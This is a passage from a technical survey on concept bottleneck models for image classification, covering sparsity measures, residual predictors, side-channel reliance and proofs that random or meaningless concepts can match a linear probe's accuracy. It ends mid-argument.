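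Srivastava and colleagues argue that a low NEC limits information leakage, because the random layer does badly when each class can use only five of its outputs. Their results with the CLIP backbone support this, but the random layer did well with a ResNet-18 that had already learned the 200 bird species. At an NEC of 5, it reached 68.9% accuracy with this backbone, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. If the embedding already separates the classes clearly, five random combinations of its features can be enough to identify a species, and accuracy at a low NEC is no longer a good test of the concepts.

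VLG-CBM's high accuracy may come partly from neurons that have learned to recognise a class instead of the concept they are named after. A model made only of such neurons could be very accurate with an NEC of 1, whatever the concepts were called. A low NEC favours concepts that separate the classes well, but NEC doesn't measure whether the neurons detect the concepts they are named after.

An NEC of 5 makes short explanations more complete. Keeping only the five largest weights per class changed about half of Label-free CBM's predictions on the bird images, but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's. A small change was nearly guaranteed, since the VLG-CBM in this test already had an average of five weights per class. The limit is meant to have this effect, so that a reader who sees five concepts sees almost everything the model used.

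Results from different papers may not be comparable, even at the same NEC. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which scores concepts by whether the image entails them rather than by plain similarity, reports 34.6% on ImageNet with ten concepts, more than double its baseline. In Srivastava and colleagues' test, Label-free CBM got 52.9% with five concepts. Differences in the backbones and their training data could easily account for a gap this large.

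The NEC also limits how many concepts a model can use in total. With seven classes and an NEC of 5, at most 35 concepts can have a non-zero weight. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) relaxes this limit with NCC, the average number of concepts needed to explain a chosen share of a prediction. NCC calculates a concept's contribution as its weight multiplied by its score, so a concept that is rarely active adds little to the count. If the share is 100%, NCC equals NEC.

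The difference in the number of concepts used is modest on large datasets. With NCC set to 5 and a share of 95%, the ImageNet model used 2,572 concepts, compared with 2,343 at an NEC of 5. The skin lesion model used 47 instead of 29.

### Choosing concepts for each image

A fixed set of concepts per class can be too rigid. If the males of a bird species are red and the females brown, the class needs concepts for both colors, although each photograph needs only one. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) therefore selects concepts for each image and leaves the final layer dense.

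Their model computes CLIP's similarity between the image and each concept, then multiplies it by a gate z_j that is either 0 or 1:

class scores = W_F (z(x) ⊙ s(x))

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The gate for concept j opens with probability σ(u_j · f(x)), where σ is the sigmoid function and u_j is a learned vector. Random choices of 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so training replaces them with a smooth approximation.

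The training loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on each gate whose probability of opening differs from a preset value of 0.0001. The penalty is 0.0001 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A gate that is always open has a divergence of about 9.2, so it adds only 0.0009 to the loss and is worth keeping open even if it improves the prediction very slightly.

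The table shows results with CLIP's ResNet-50 and Label-free CBM's concept lists. The last column is the share of active concepts multiplied by the length of the list.

| Dataset | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates | Share of concepts active | Active concepts per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.90% | 86.50% | 2.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.40% | 67.60% | 9.30% | 77 |
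| Birds | 64.70% | 72.26% | 21.3% | 45 |
| Places365 | 52.90% | 52.70% | 8.28% | 182 |
| ImageNet | 71.20% | 72.20% | 8.53% | 384 |

With the larger ViT-B/16 backbone, the gates also raised accuracy on every dataset except Places365, where it fell by 1.8 points. ImageNet accuracy reached 79.3% with 7% of the concepts active.

The explanations are longer than these percentages suggest. An ImageNet prediction with 384 active concepts is far harder to read than one from Label-free CBM, which has about 35 weights per class. Only CIFAR-10 has few enough active concepts for a person to check them all. The final layer is also dense, so no class has a short rule that someone could read before seeing any images.

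Ignoring most of the concepts makes the model more accurate, probably in part because the gates take the embedding directly as input and are trained on the class labels. Even if every concept had the same score on every image, the pattern of open and closed gates could still identify the class. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that the concept scores don't contain.

In a follow-up paper, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) tested whether the open gates match human annotations. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes that are both active and present divided by the number that are at least one of the two. The earlier model scored 9.5% on the birds and 15.7% on SUN, a collection of scenes. An open gate evidently means that a concept is useful for the prediction, not necessarily that it is visible. Noise in the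 bird annotations probably also lowers the bird score.

The follow-up model adds a second level, which splits the image into 16 patches and compares them with detailed attributes. The first level determines which attributes the second may use. The second level raised the index to 17.6% on the birds and 16.8% on SUN, both still low. It correctly classified 73.2% of the bird images with about 30% of the attributes active, and 78.5% of the ImageNet images with 15% active. However, the first level uses the class names as its concepts, so the model has partly classified the image before it compares the patches with the attributes.

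Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, also make the concept scores sparse instead of the final layer. They pass CLIP's scores through an additional linear layer and compare three ways of training it. The first uses a contrastive loss like CLIP's own. The second adds random noise to the scores inside that loss and applies a softmax, together called Gumbel-Softmax. Lowering the softmax's temperature during training pushes the output towards a single concept. The third penalises the absolute values of the new layer's weights.

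| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive | 84.75% | 68.46% | 67.04% | 40.22% | 70.22% |
| Gumbel-Softmax | 91.17% | 74.88% | 80.02% | 41.34% | 71.61% |
| Absolute-value penalty | 85.11% | 73.24% | 74.91% | 40.87% | 71.02% |
| Linear probe | 96.12% | 80.03% | 79.29% | 48.33% | 83.90% |

The Gumbel-Softmax version was the most accurate of the three on every dataset, beating the plain contrastive loss by 13 points on the birds. It slightly outperformed the linear probe there but was 12 points below it on ImageNet. Semenov and colleagues also report higher accuracy than Label-free CBM on three of the five datasets. However, they used CLIP's ViT-L/14, a much stronger backbone than the ResNets in Label-free CBM, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of sparse scores. They leave open how well the approach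 would work with a sparse final layer.

### What people gain from sparsity

The clearest evidence that sparsity helps people comes from networks without named concepts. Wong and colleagues showed raters images representing five randomly chosen features that a model used to recognise an ImageNet class, along with each feature's weight. Without being told the class, the raters then guessed which of three photographs the model would consider the best match for it. They were right 63.0% of the time for the model with a sparse final layer and 35.6% of the time for the one with a dense final layer, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing.

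The largest weights in a sparse final layer account for more of the model's accuracy than those in a dense one. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten largest weights per class, ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8% for the sparse model and from 74.0% to 58.5% for the dense model.

Sparsity made little difference to which explanations people preferred when the concepts were named. In Oikarinen and colleagues' preference study, workers had no clear preference between the sparse and dense versions of Label-free CBM. They favoured Label-free CBM over the standard network in 64.2% of ratings, and over the standard network with a sparse final layer in 65.2%. Excluding workers who gave inconsistent answers raised these figures to 74.4% and 78.8%.

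Oikarinen and colleagues hadn't expected this result, but their explanation is convincing. The workers saw only the names of the top five concepts, which are often similar in both versions. They couldn't see that those five account for most of the sparse model's prediction but very little of the dense model's. The study therefore shows that people like named concepts, but it couldn't have detected the main advantage of sparsity.

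Another possible advantage is that people can find and correct faulty weights. Oikarinen and colleagues sort their ImageNet model's errors into four types: a wrong or ambiguous label, a missing concept, a wrong concept score, and a wrong weight in the final layer. They corrected some of the weight errors by hand. When the model classified a photograph of a hamper as a shopping basket, they raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for "hamper" and lowered it by the same amount for "shopping basket", because hampers are more often woven.

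The size of the change follows from the class scores. If the wrong class leads by Δ and the concept's score is s, changing both weights by δ closes the gap by 2δs. To put the right class ahead by a margin m, the change has to be

δ = (Δ + m) / (2s)

When the lead is 1.2, the concept score is 3 and the margin is 0.3, δ is 0.25. This is a substantial change because the largest weights for a class are usually between 0.5 and 1.

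Five such edits raised accuracy on the validation images from 71.98% to 72.02%. They corrected 38 predictions and made 17 correct ones wrong. The overall gain is tiny because the edits changed only ten weights and affected ten of the 1,000 classes. On the 500 images from those classes, accuracy rose by 4.2 points. The gain on new images would probably be smaller, because Oikarinen and colleagues report five edits they had already found to be beneficial. The same kind of edit would also work in a dense layer, but sparsity makes it easier to find the wrong weight.

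When Midavaine and colleagues repeated the post-hoc CBM user study, deleting the concepts that volunteers chose lowered accuracy, so the original study is weaker evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend checking each edit on validation data before using it, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues' volunteers had no images from the setting where the edited model would be tested.

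## Residual predictors: letting part of the prediction bypass the concepts

A bottleneck can also lose accuracy because its concept set lacks something the task needs, which seems to be the case for the 170 general-purpose concepts on CIFAR-100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer PCBM-h, a hybrid version of post-hoc CBM that adds a residual predictor, a second classifier that takes the embedding directly as input.

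### Fitting what the concepts miss

PCBM-h starts from a finished post-hoc CBM and freezes its concept vectors and final layer. It then trains the residual predictor, a linear classifier with weights W_r and constants b_r, so that the sum of the two outputs predicts the correct class:

class scores = W_F s(x) + b + W_r f(x) + b_r

A penalty on the squares of the residual weights discourages large ones.

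Since s(x) = W_c f(x), the sum is a linear classifier on the embedding, with weights W_F W_c + W_r. If a linear probe has weights V, setting W_r = V − W_F W_c makes the combined weights equal V. This works with any concept set, even a useless one, so the accuracy of PCBM-h is not evidence that its concepts are good.

Rocchi and colleagues instead describe the model as a single layer that takes both the concept scores and the embedding as input. This layer also adds two linear terms, so it can make the same predictions. But if both sets of weights train together, the concept weights no longer have a clear meaning. Suppose the tiger class has a weight of 1.0 on "striped fur" and the residual adds 0.2 along the same direction of the embedding, for a total of 1.2. A concept weight of −1.0 and a residual weight of 2.2 give the same total and the same predictions, but a reader would see stripes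 counting against tigers. A penalty on the weights would favour one split over another, but not necessarily the one that best describes the concept's role.

Fitting the concepts first avoids this. The concept weights in PCBM-h are exactly those of the model without a residual, so they show how well the concepts can predict on their own and which ones matter. As Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge, the weights don't show a concept's net effect in the hybrid, because the residual can strengthen or cancel it.

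### How much accuracy comes back

The table gives accuracy for the CIFAR datasets and mean average precision for COCO-Stuff.

| Dataset | Original model | Labelled concepts | With residual | Text concepts | With residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| COCO-Stuff | 77.0% | 74.1% | 76.8% | 75.5% | 76.9% |

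On CIFAR-100, the residual recovers about 90% of the lost accuracy with either kind of concept and reduces the gap between them from 8 points to 1.1. Both results are expected, since both hybrids can match the same linear probe. The remaining loss of a point or two must come from how the residual is trained, perhaps from its penalty or from stopping after 10 epochs.

The residual nearly closes the gap with the original network on the birds (61.0% against 61.2%) and on the HAM10000 skin lesions. On the SIIM-ISIC lesions, it raises the AUROC from 0.736 to 0.801, but the standard error is 0.056, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

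Other groups report accuracies of 66.8% to 69.9% for PCBM-h on CIFAR-100, with linear probes at about 70% each time, so a difference of a point or two between methods from different papers means little. Yang and colleagues reported the 69.9% figure, and their own method, LaBo, reached 69.1% on the same backbone without a residual.

### When the residual changes a prediction

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concepts. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the labelled concepts, they grouped test images by the concept-based model's confidence and compared its predictions with the hybrid's. The two mostly agreed when the concept-based model was confident, and disagreed mainly when it was unsure and often wrong. They also report that every changed prediction fixed a mistake.

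This pattern is reassuring about accuracy but less so about explanations. Adding almost any moderate term to a classifier's scores will change its least confident predictions first, so the pattern doesn't show that the concepts take priority over the residual. Even when a prediction stays the same, most of its score may come from the residual.

The accuracies also show how often the concepts fail to explain a correct answer. On CIFAR-100 with labelled concepts, the hybrid is right on 68.0% of images and the concepts alone on 52.0%. So on at least 16% of all images, or nearly a quarter of those the hybrid gets right, the concepts alone give the wrong class. With text concepts, this happens on at least 13% of all images.

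### An image on which the two parts disagree

Yang and colleagues object that PCBM-h "effectively ensembles CBM with an end-to-end model", which undermines its interpretability. The tiger and lion example from the start shows the problem, using the same concept scores and weights with invented outputs for the residual.

| | Tiger | Lion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Striped fur | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| Mane (absent) | 0.4 | −0.8 |
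| Concepts together | 1.9 | −1.1 |
| Residual | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Class score | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The model predicts lion, although both concepts count against it. The photograph might show a tiger in the kind of dry grass that usually surrounds lions, with the residual responding to the grass. Or it might show a lioness whose fur looks striped in the shade, with the residual correcting CLIP's mistake. The table would be the same in both cases.

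If the image shows a tiger, a person can't fix the error by correcting a concept, because both concept scores are already right. Raising the "striped fur" score from 1.5 to 2.0 would change the prediction to tiger, by 0.9 to 0.8, but it would make an accurate score inaccurate.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that a user can drop the residual. In this example, the prediction is then "tiger", and the concepts explain it completely. But this prediction comes from a different model, which classifies only 52.0% of CIFAR-100 images correctly with labelled concepts. Keeping the residual gives higher accuracy, but the concepts then explain only part of each prediction.

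An explanation can also show the residual's contribution next to those of the concepts. In this example, the concepts put tiger ahead by 3.0 points and the residual moves the score 3.5 points towards lion. A reader would then know not to trust the concepts as an explanation, but would not know what the residual had detected. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and suggest that later work limit the residual's influence.

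Tapli and colleagues share the objection, which is why their bottleneck imitates a linear probe during training instead of adding a residual.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat the residual as a side channel, meaning any route to the prediction other than the concepts. They distinguish between understanding how a model combines its inputs and understanding the inputs themselves. A model can combine its inputs in a way people can follow, as PCBM-h does by adding two scores, and still base its decision on inputs nobody can interpret.

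Their measure, the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS), compares each normal prediction with one in which the side channel carries no information about the image. To get the second prediction, they can average over the side-channel values from the training images. SIS is the share of images for which the two predictions agree:

SIS = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ(x_i) = ȳ(x_i)]

where ŷ is the normal prediction and ȳ the one without image-specific side-channel information.

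A test-set score is an estimate, and the probability that it is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of test images. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but their formula gives about 56% to 64%. An interval as narrow as theirs would require about 4,600 images.

They didn't test PCBM-h, but its published accuracies limit how well it could do on a similar measure. With labelled concepts on CIFAR-100, at most 84% of its predictions can stay the same when the residual is dropped.

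SIS depends only on whether removing the residual changes the predicted class. If the concepts favoured tiger by 0.1 and the residual favoured it by 3.0, the prediction would stay the same without the residual, and the image would count as independent of the side channel. A high SIS therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts contribute most of the class score.

Debot and Marra also use the comparison in training, by penalising differences between the two modes' outputs. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labelled attributes, and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. The penalty reduced this reliance, sometimes with almost no loss of accuracy. For a model with a linear final layer, the most accurate version with the penalty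 reached 84.75% on CelebA, compared with 84.94% without it. For predicting whether a person looks young, many of the unpenalised model's largest weights were on unnamed side-channel neurons, while the penalised model's large weights were on concepts such as grey hair.

On the digit task, the penalty could not make models with simple final layers both accurate and independent of the side channel. The digits determine the sum, but a linear layer can't compute the right class from them. These models were therefore very inaccurate unless they relied on the side channel, which can supply a missing computation as well as missing information.

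### Corrections that the residual ignores

Deleting a misleading concept, such as "dog" for tables, removes only the concept-based part of the shortcut, and the residual may still contain the rest. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' editing tests, deletion with rescaling raised the hybrid's accuracy from 65.7% to 71.3%, a gain of 5.6 points, compared with a gain of 9.4 points without a residual. When volunteers chose the deletions, the gains were almost equal, at 9.4 and 9.9 points. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because Midavaine and colleagues' replication failed.

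Correcting a concept score for a single image has the same weakness, since the residual still reads the original embedding. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this by modelling concepts and residual variables as jointly Gaussian. When a person corrects the concepts, the expected residual becomes

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

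where μ_r and μ_c are the original predictions for the residual and the concepts, z_c holds the corrected concept values, Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts and Σ_rc is the covariance between residual and concepts. With one concept of variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the residual variable by 1.

Training also penalises wrong predictions made after correcting all the concepts. Marcou and colleagues tested the model with deliberately incomplete concept sets, such as 22 of the 112 bird attributes. It was more accurate than competing concept-based models, and corrections remained effective. But the model needs human concept labels, and its residual variables still have no names.

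### Turning the residual back into concepts

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the residual to find which concepts are missing. The method adds a few free vectors to the named concepts and scores each image on both. Each training step first updates the named concepts' weights as if the free vectors didn't exist, then holds those weights fixed while updating the free vectors and their weights. PCBM-h also fits the named concepts before the residual.

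The method then replaces the free vectors one at a time. It trains each replacement on the class labels, with an added loss that pulls it towards the closest entries in a list of candidate words. The replacement is then added to the named concepts. The candidates are nouns and adjectives from descriptions of objects in photographs. In one example, the added concept "nectar" helped the model distinguish honeybees from dragonflies. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the concept may represent the flower instead.

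On CIFAR-100, the finished model has 372 original concepts and 15 discovered ones. It reached 67.9% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for Shang and colleagues' own run of PCBM-h and about 70% for the linear probe. However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported a higher accuracy, 69.1%, for PCBM-h with text concepts. On the birds, discovery raised accuracy only from 59.9% to 62.4%, while the probe reached 72.1%. The candidate list probably lacks words specific enough to separate similar species.

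Training in this order doesn't by itself make a model rely less on its side channel. Debot and Marra applied a training rule from this method to another model, and it raised SIS only slightly.

In *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025), half of the concept layer consists of phrases from GPT-3.5 and half of learned vectors, and one linear layer takes both as input. After training, a translator based on GPT-2 generates a phrase for each learned vector, without a candidate list. The translator was trained to reconstruct captions and concept phrases from their CLIP embeddings. The model reached 68.4% on CIFAR-100.

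That accuracy depends little on the names. Besides the classification loss, Liu and colleagues use losses that tie each vector to a class, keep the vectors distinct, and make them resemble the phrases' embeddings. They had GPT-4o judge whether the translated concepts had any relationship to the image. With the classification loss alone, about 0.05% of the concepts passed, and accuracy was 84.60%. Adding the other losses raised the share that passed to 46.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.54%.

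Some of the learned vectors may also come close to duplicating the class names. One loss pulls each vector towards a similarity of 0.85 with its class name, and Label-free CBM deletes concepts above that level. On the bird data, the learned vectors had a similarity of 0.40 to the class names, compared with 0.19 for GPT-3.5's phrases.

Replacing more of the phrases with learned vectors raises accuracy further. The table shows average accuracy over ten datasets with ten concepts per class. It also shows the share of translated concepts that GPT-4o accepted on the bird dataset, taken from the supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

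| Share of learned vectors | Accuracy | Translated concepts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 84.27% | – |
| 20% | 85.47% | 42.2% |
| 40% | 86.28% | 44.6% |
| 60% | 86.51% | 43.3% |
| 80% | 86.87% | 40.1% |
| 100% | 87.13% | 39.0% |

The model matches the linear probe's average of 87.09% only when every concept starts as an unnamed vector rather than a phrase. Nothing then formally bypasses the concept layer, and a side-channel measure such as SIS would have nothing to remove. However, GPT-4o rejected about six in ten of the names later given to these vectors.

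## When a linear bottleneck can do whatever a linear probe can

If a bottleneck's concept layer and final layer are both linear and it has enough concepts, some choice of final-layer weights reproduces a linear probe exactly, without a residual predictor and whatever the concepts are. In that case, high accuracy is no evidence that the concept scores measure what their names suggest.

### Two linear layers multiply into one

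The argument requires a linear concept layer with at least d linearly independent rows and a final layer that can take any weights.

With a linear concept layer, the class scores are W_F W_c f(x) + b. The product W_F W_c is an N × d matrix, the same shape as a linear probe's weight matrix, so a linear probe can compute anything the bottleneck can. Standardising the concept scores doesn't change this, because W_F and b can absorb the shift and rescaling.

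Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. They conclude that the concept layer is "mathematically redundant" and that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the concept set. The product alone doesn't prove this, because its rank is at most k. A bottleneck with few concepts can therefore copy only some probes, and the concepts determine which ones.

The conclusion does follow if W_c has d independent rows, which requires k ≥ d. The embedding can then be computed from the concept scores with the pseudoinverse of W_c:

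W_c⁺ = (W_cᵀ W_c)⁻¹ W_cᵀ, so that W_c⁺ s(x) = f(x)

For a probe with weights V, setting W_F = V W_c⁺ gives W_F W_c = V. The bottleneck and the probe then make the same predictions on every image.

The tiger and lion example has d = 2. When multiplied out, its tiger score is 1.4 times the first embedding coordinate plus 5.2 times the second, minus 2.34. Its lion score is 2.6 times the first minus 3.2 times the second, minus 1.26. We can replace "striped fur" and "mane" with "jurisprudence" and "emperors", and give these the arbitrary concept vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The image's embedding, (0.8, 0.6), then scores 1.4 on "jurisprudence" and 0.2 on "emperors".

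| Concept | Score | Weight, tiger | Contribution, tiger | Weight, lion | Contribution, lion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jurisprudence | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.62 | −0.3 | −0.42 |
| Emperors | 0.2 | −1.9 | −0.38 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Constant | | | −2.34 | | −1.26 |
| Class score | | | 1.90 | | −1.10 |

The class scores are the same as before, and would be for any other image, but the concept that contributes most to the tiger prediction is now "jurisprudence".

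One arbitrary concept isn't enough to reproduce the original classifier. The embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, 0) both score 1.4 on "jurisprudence", so no final layer can separate them using that score alone. The original classifier labels the first a tiger, by 3.0 points, and the second a lion, by 2.76. A single concept could reproduce the classifier only if its vector lay along (−1, 7), the direction in which the weights of the two classes differ.

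More generally, a prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so copying a given probe for N classes takes at most N − 1 directions. A ten-class bottleneck can therefore match its probe with far fewer than d concepts if those concepts span the nine directions the probe uses.

### Concept layers with random weights

Srivastava and colleagues prove how closely a completely random concept layer can approximate a probe. Every entry of W_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and the embedding varies at least a little in every direction. The target is a class score wᵀf(x) + b. For each random layer, take the final-layer weights that fit this score best and compute the mean squared error over images. The average of that error over random layers, E(k), satisfies

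E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d

E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embedding along any direction.

In the proof, the final layer's constant removes any average error, so the remaining error comes only from the part of w that no combination of the rows of W_c can reproduce. The rows span a uniformly random k-dimensional subspace, which captures k/d of w's squared length on average. The part outside it therefore has 1 − k/d of the squared length on average, and it causes a squared error of at most λ_max times its own squared length.

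For an embedding with 512 dimensions, the bound falls by half with 256 random concepts and by only an eighth with 64. It can be very loose because it is calculated as if the embedding varied as much in every direction as in its most variable one. The bound also applies to the error in the class scores, and a classifier can still choose the right class when its scores are somewhat wrong.

Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the result to embeddings that lie in a subspace with only m dimensions. Each embedding is then f(x) = Uz, where the m columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and z holds m coordinates. The concept scores are W_c U z. If W_c is random and k ≥ m, the matrix W_c U has m independent columns with probability 1, so

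f(x) = U (W_c U)⁺ s(x)

So only m concepts are needed, and m may be much smaller than d. Real embeddings probably don't lie exactly in such a subspace, but if most of their variation does, a random layer can nearly match the probe even when k is much smaller than d.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider embeddings that lie on a curved surface. An existing theorem implies that the number of random projections needed to preserve distances on the surface grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. Recovering the embedding may then require a non-linear classifier, so this result is less relevant to bottlenecks with a linear final layer.

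### Which designs meet the conditions

| Model | Concepts | Embedding dimensions | Final layer | Can it copy any probe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | Sparse, with a dense variant | Dense variant only, given enough independent rows |
| Label-free CBM, Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | Sparse, with a dense variant | Dense variant only, given enough independent rows |
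| Label-free CBM, CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | Sparse, with a dense variant | No |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 211 | 512 | Sparse, with a dense variant | No |
| LaBo, birds | 10,000 | 768 | Dense, positive weights | Possibly its predictions, but not its range of scores |
| Yan and colleagues, birds | 32 | 512 | Dense | No |

According to the concept counts that Oikarinen and colleagues report for Label-free CBM, the ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as its backbone has features, but the CIFAR-100 and bird models have too few concepts to reproduce every linear probe. The general claim that linear bottlenecks are equivalent to linear probes is therefore too strong, even for this method.

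Yang and colleagues use 50 concepts per class in LaBo, which usually gives far more concepts in total than the embedding has dimensions. LaBo's softmax allows only positive weights, but as shown earlier, the model may still be able to rank the classes exactly as a linear probe does.

A sparse final layer breaks the third condition, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. With about 30 non-zero weights, a class's weight vector has to be a combination of 30 rows of W_c, which span only a small part of a 2,048-dimensional space. But each class can use a different 30, and a backbone trained on the same classes may make suitable rows easy to find. With the ResNet-18 already trained on the bird species, Srivastava and colleagues' random layer averaged 73.4% over models with 5 to 30 concepts per class, while Label-free CBM averaged 69.1%. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the random layer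 reached 62.0% and Label-free CBM 67.9%.

A small concept set breaks the second condition. With 32 concepts, W_F W_c has rank at most 32, while a probe for 200 species can need up to 199 directions.

### Why the dense Label-free CBM trails its probe

On ImageNet, the dense Label-free CBM is about two percentage points less accurate than the standard network, whose last layer is also a linear classifier on the same embedding. With 4,505 concepts over 2,048 features, the CBM seems to have enough capacity to match the standard network's accuracy.

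One possible reason is that far fewer than 2,048 of its concepts are independent. The concept layer is trained to match CLIP's scores, and each score is a dot product with CLIP's image embedding, which has between 512 and 1,024 dimensions in the released models. If the layer were an ordinary least-squares fit to those scores, W_c could have no more independent rows than the embedding has dimensions, however long the concept list. The layer is trained with cos cubed instead, so this limit holds only approximately. But a probe for 1,000 classes can need up to 999 directions, and a layer trained to match CLIP may not include the right ones.

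Training may also fail to find weights that exist in principle. Nearly parallel concept vectors can reproduce a probe only with large weights that almost cancel. For example, making (0, 1) from (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.14) takes weights of about −7.1 and 7.1. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early discourages this solution.

Tapli and colleagues' results suggest that training explains much of the gap, at least in their own linear bottleneck. On ImageNet100, the bottleneck reached 88.0% accuracy and the linear probe 91.3%. Rewarding the final layer for matching the probe's outputs raised the bottleneck to 90.4% with the same architecture, so it had the capacity to close at least 2.4 points of the 3.3-point gap.

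### Random words, random strings and random directions

Yan and colleagues ran their random-phrase test on the birds with CLIP ViT-B/32, whose embedding has 512 dimensions. With 512 concepts, the random phrases did about as well as GPT-3's descriptions. Cutting the number to 256 did little harm, but with 64 the random phrases fell far behind. This fits the matrix argument, since 512 independent vectors are just enough to recover the embedding. The result with 256 suggests that much of the useful variation lies in fewer dimensions.

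Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases do well because their text vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. That seems unlikely, because Bhalla and colleagues found that CLIP's text vectors usually have clearly positive similarities. In principle, the vectors only need to be linearly independent, although perpendicular ones would make training easier.

They also tried phrases made of one to three random colours and the word "wings". These did worse than random phrases when there were many concepts and better when there were few. Presumably their text vectors are so similar that using more of them adds little information, but in a small set it helps that each phrase describes something a bird can have.

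Tapli and colleagues used even less meaningful concepts. One list had 2,500 random strings of 5 to 14 letters, such as "hboxpfschan". Another had words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio", "magistrate" and "enjoy". With either list, a linear bottleneck on a ResNet-50 was more than 85% accurate on ImageNet100, close to its accuracy with GPT-3's concepts. With a ReLU added to the concept layer, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

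Schmalwasser and colleagues built a frozen concept layer on CLIP's ResNet-50 from random unit-length vectors, without using any text, and trained only a linear final layer with an elastic net penalty. As they added random vectors, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBM, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM, with concepts from BRODEN, ConceptNet or a GPT model, did only marginally better than random layers of the same size. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird images and synthetic shapes.

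They also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embedding from the random concept scores, and its error fell steadily as the number of concepts grew. This is the most direct evidence for why meaningless concepts are sufficient to reach the reported accuracies, because it shows that the scores still contain much of the original embedding.

Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM beat random layers when each class can use only a few concepts, as Srivastava and colleagues showed at an NEC of 5. They may not do so on a backbone that already separates the classes.

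### Information leakage

Information leakage occurs when concept scores carry class information that the concepts' names don't describe. In the "jurisprudence" model, all the useful information is leakage. But correct concept scores can leak too. Suppose tigers score about 2.1 on "striped fur" and zebras about 1.5. Both are striped, so both scores are reasonable, but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. A reader who sees "striped fur" in the explanation would not know what the model had detected.

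Schmalwasser and colleagues treat leakage and unfaithful concepts as separate faults, and their experiment with synthetic shapes supports this. A concept layer trained on true labels from the task's own images identified every concept correctly, but with a trained final layer the model still scored 0.56 on a published measure of leakage, where 0 means no leakage. Concept vectors learned from visually different images were right only 77% of the time, yet the leakage score was lower, at 0.41. If a fixed rule maps concepts to classes, the score is 0 by definition, however wrong the concepts are.

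### What the argument leaves open

Concept scores can be correct even when the bottleneck has the same capacity as a linear probe. The "striped fur" model and the "jurisprudence" model compute the same function, and the first may still be a good explanation of it. The matrix argument applies equally to both, so it is no reason to distrust the first in particular.

The final layer of a linear model still receives only the concept scores, so Tapli and colleagues are misleading when they go further and say that the model ignores its concept layer. Raising the "jurisprudence" score by 1 adds 3.3 to the tiger score, as the printed weight implies, so the model does use the concept, although the concept is misnamed.

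Accuracy can't distinguish these two models. Checking whether a "striped fur" score is correct requires comparing it with the images, for example through human labels or raters. The fixed-rule test on synthetic shapes made this comparison indirectly and exposed errors that a trained final layer had hidden.

Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant concepts with irrelevant ones. This is a sensible minimum, since a model that does equally well with random strings gives no reason to believe its explanations. But if the model does much better with relevant concepts, that shows only that they are useful, and a neuron that has learned to recognise the class would be useful whatever concept it was labelled with.

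### Whether non-linearity solves the problem

Tapli and colleagues write that their ReLU prevents the model from bypassing the concepts through matrix multiplication. But the ReLU comes before the last linear step of the concept layer. Without the constants in the concept layer, the class scores are

W_F W_2 ReLU(W_1 f(x)) + b

W_F and W_2 still multiply into one matrix, so the same argument applies to the hidden features ReLU(W_1 f(x)) instead of the embedding. Those features can contain the whole embedding, because any number u satisfies

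u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u)

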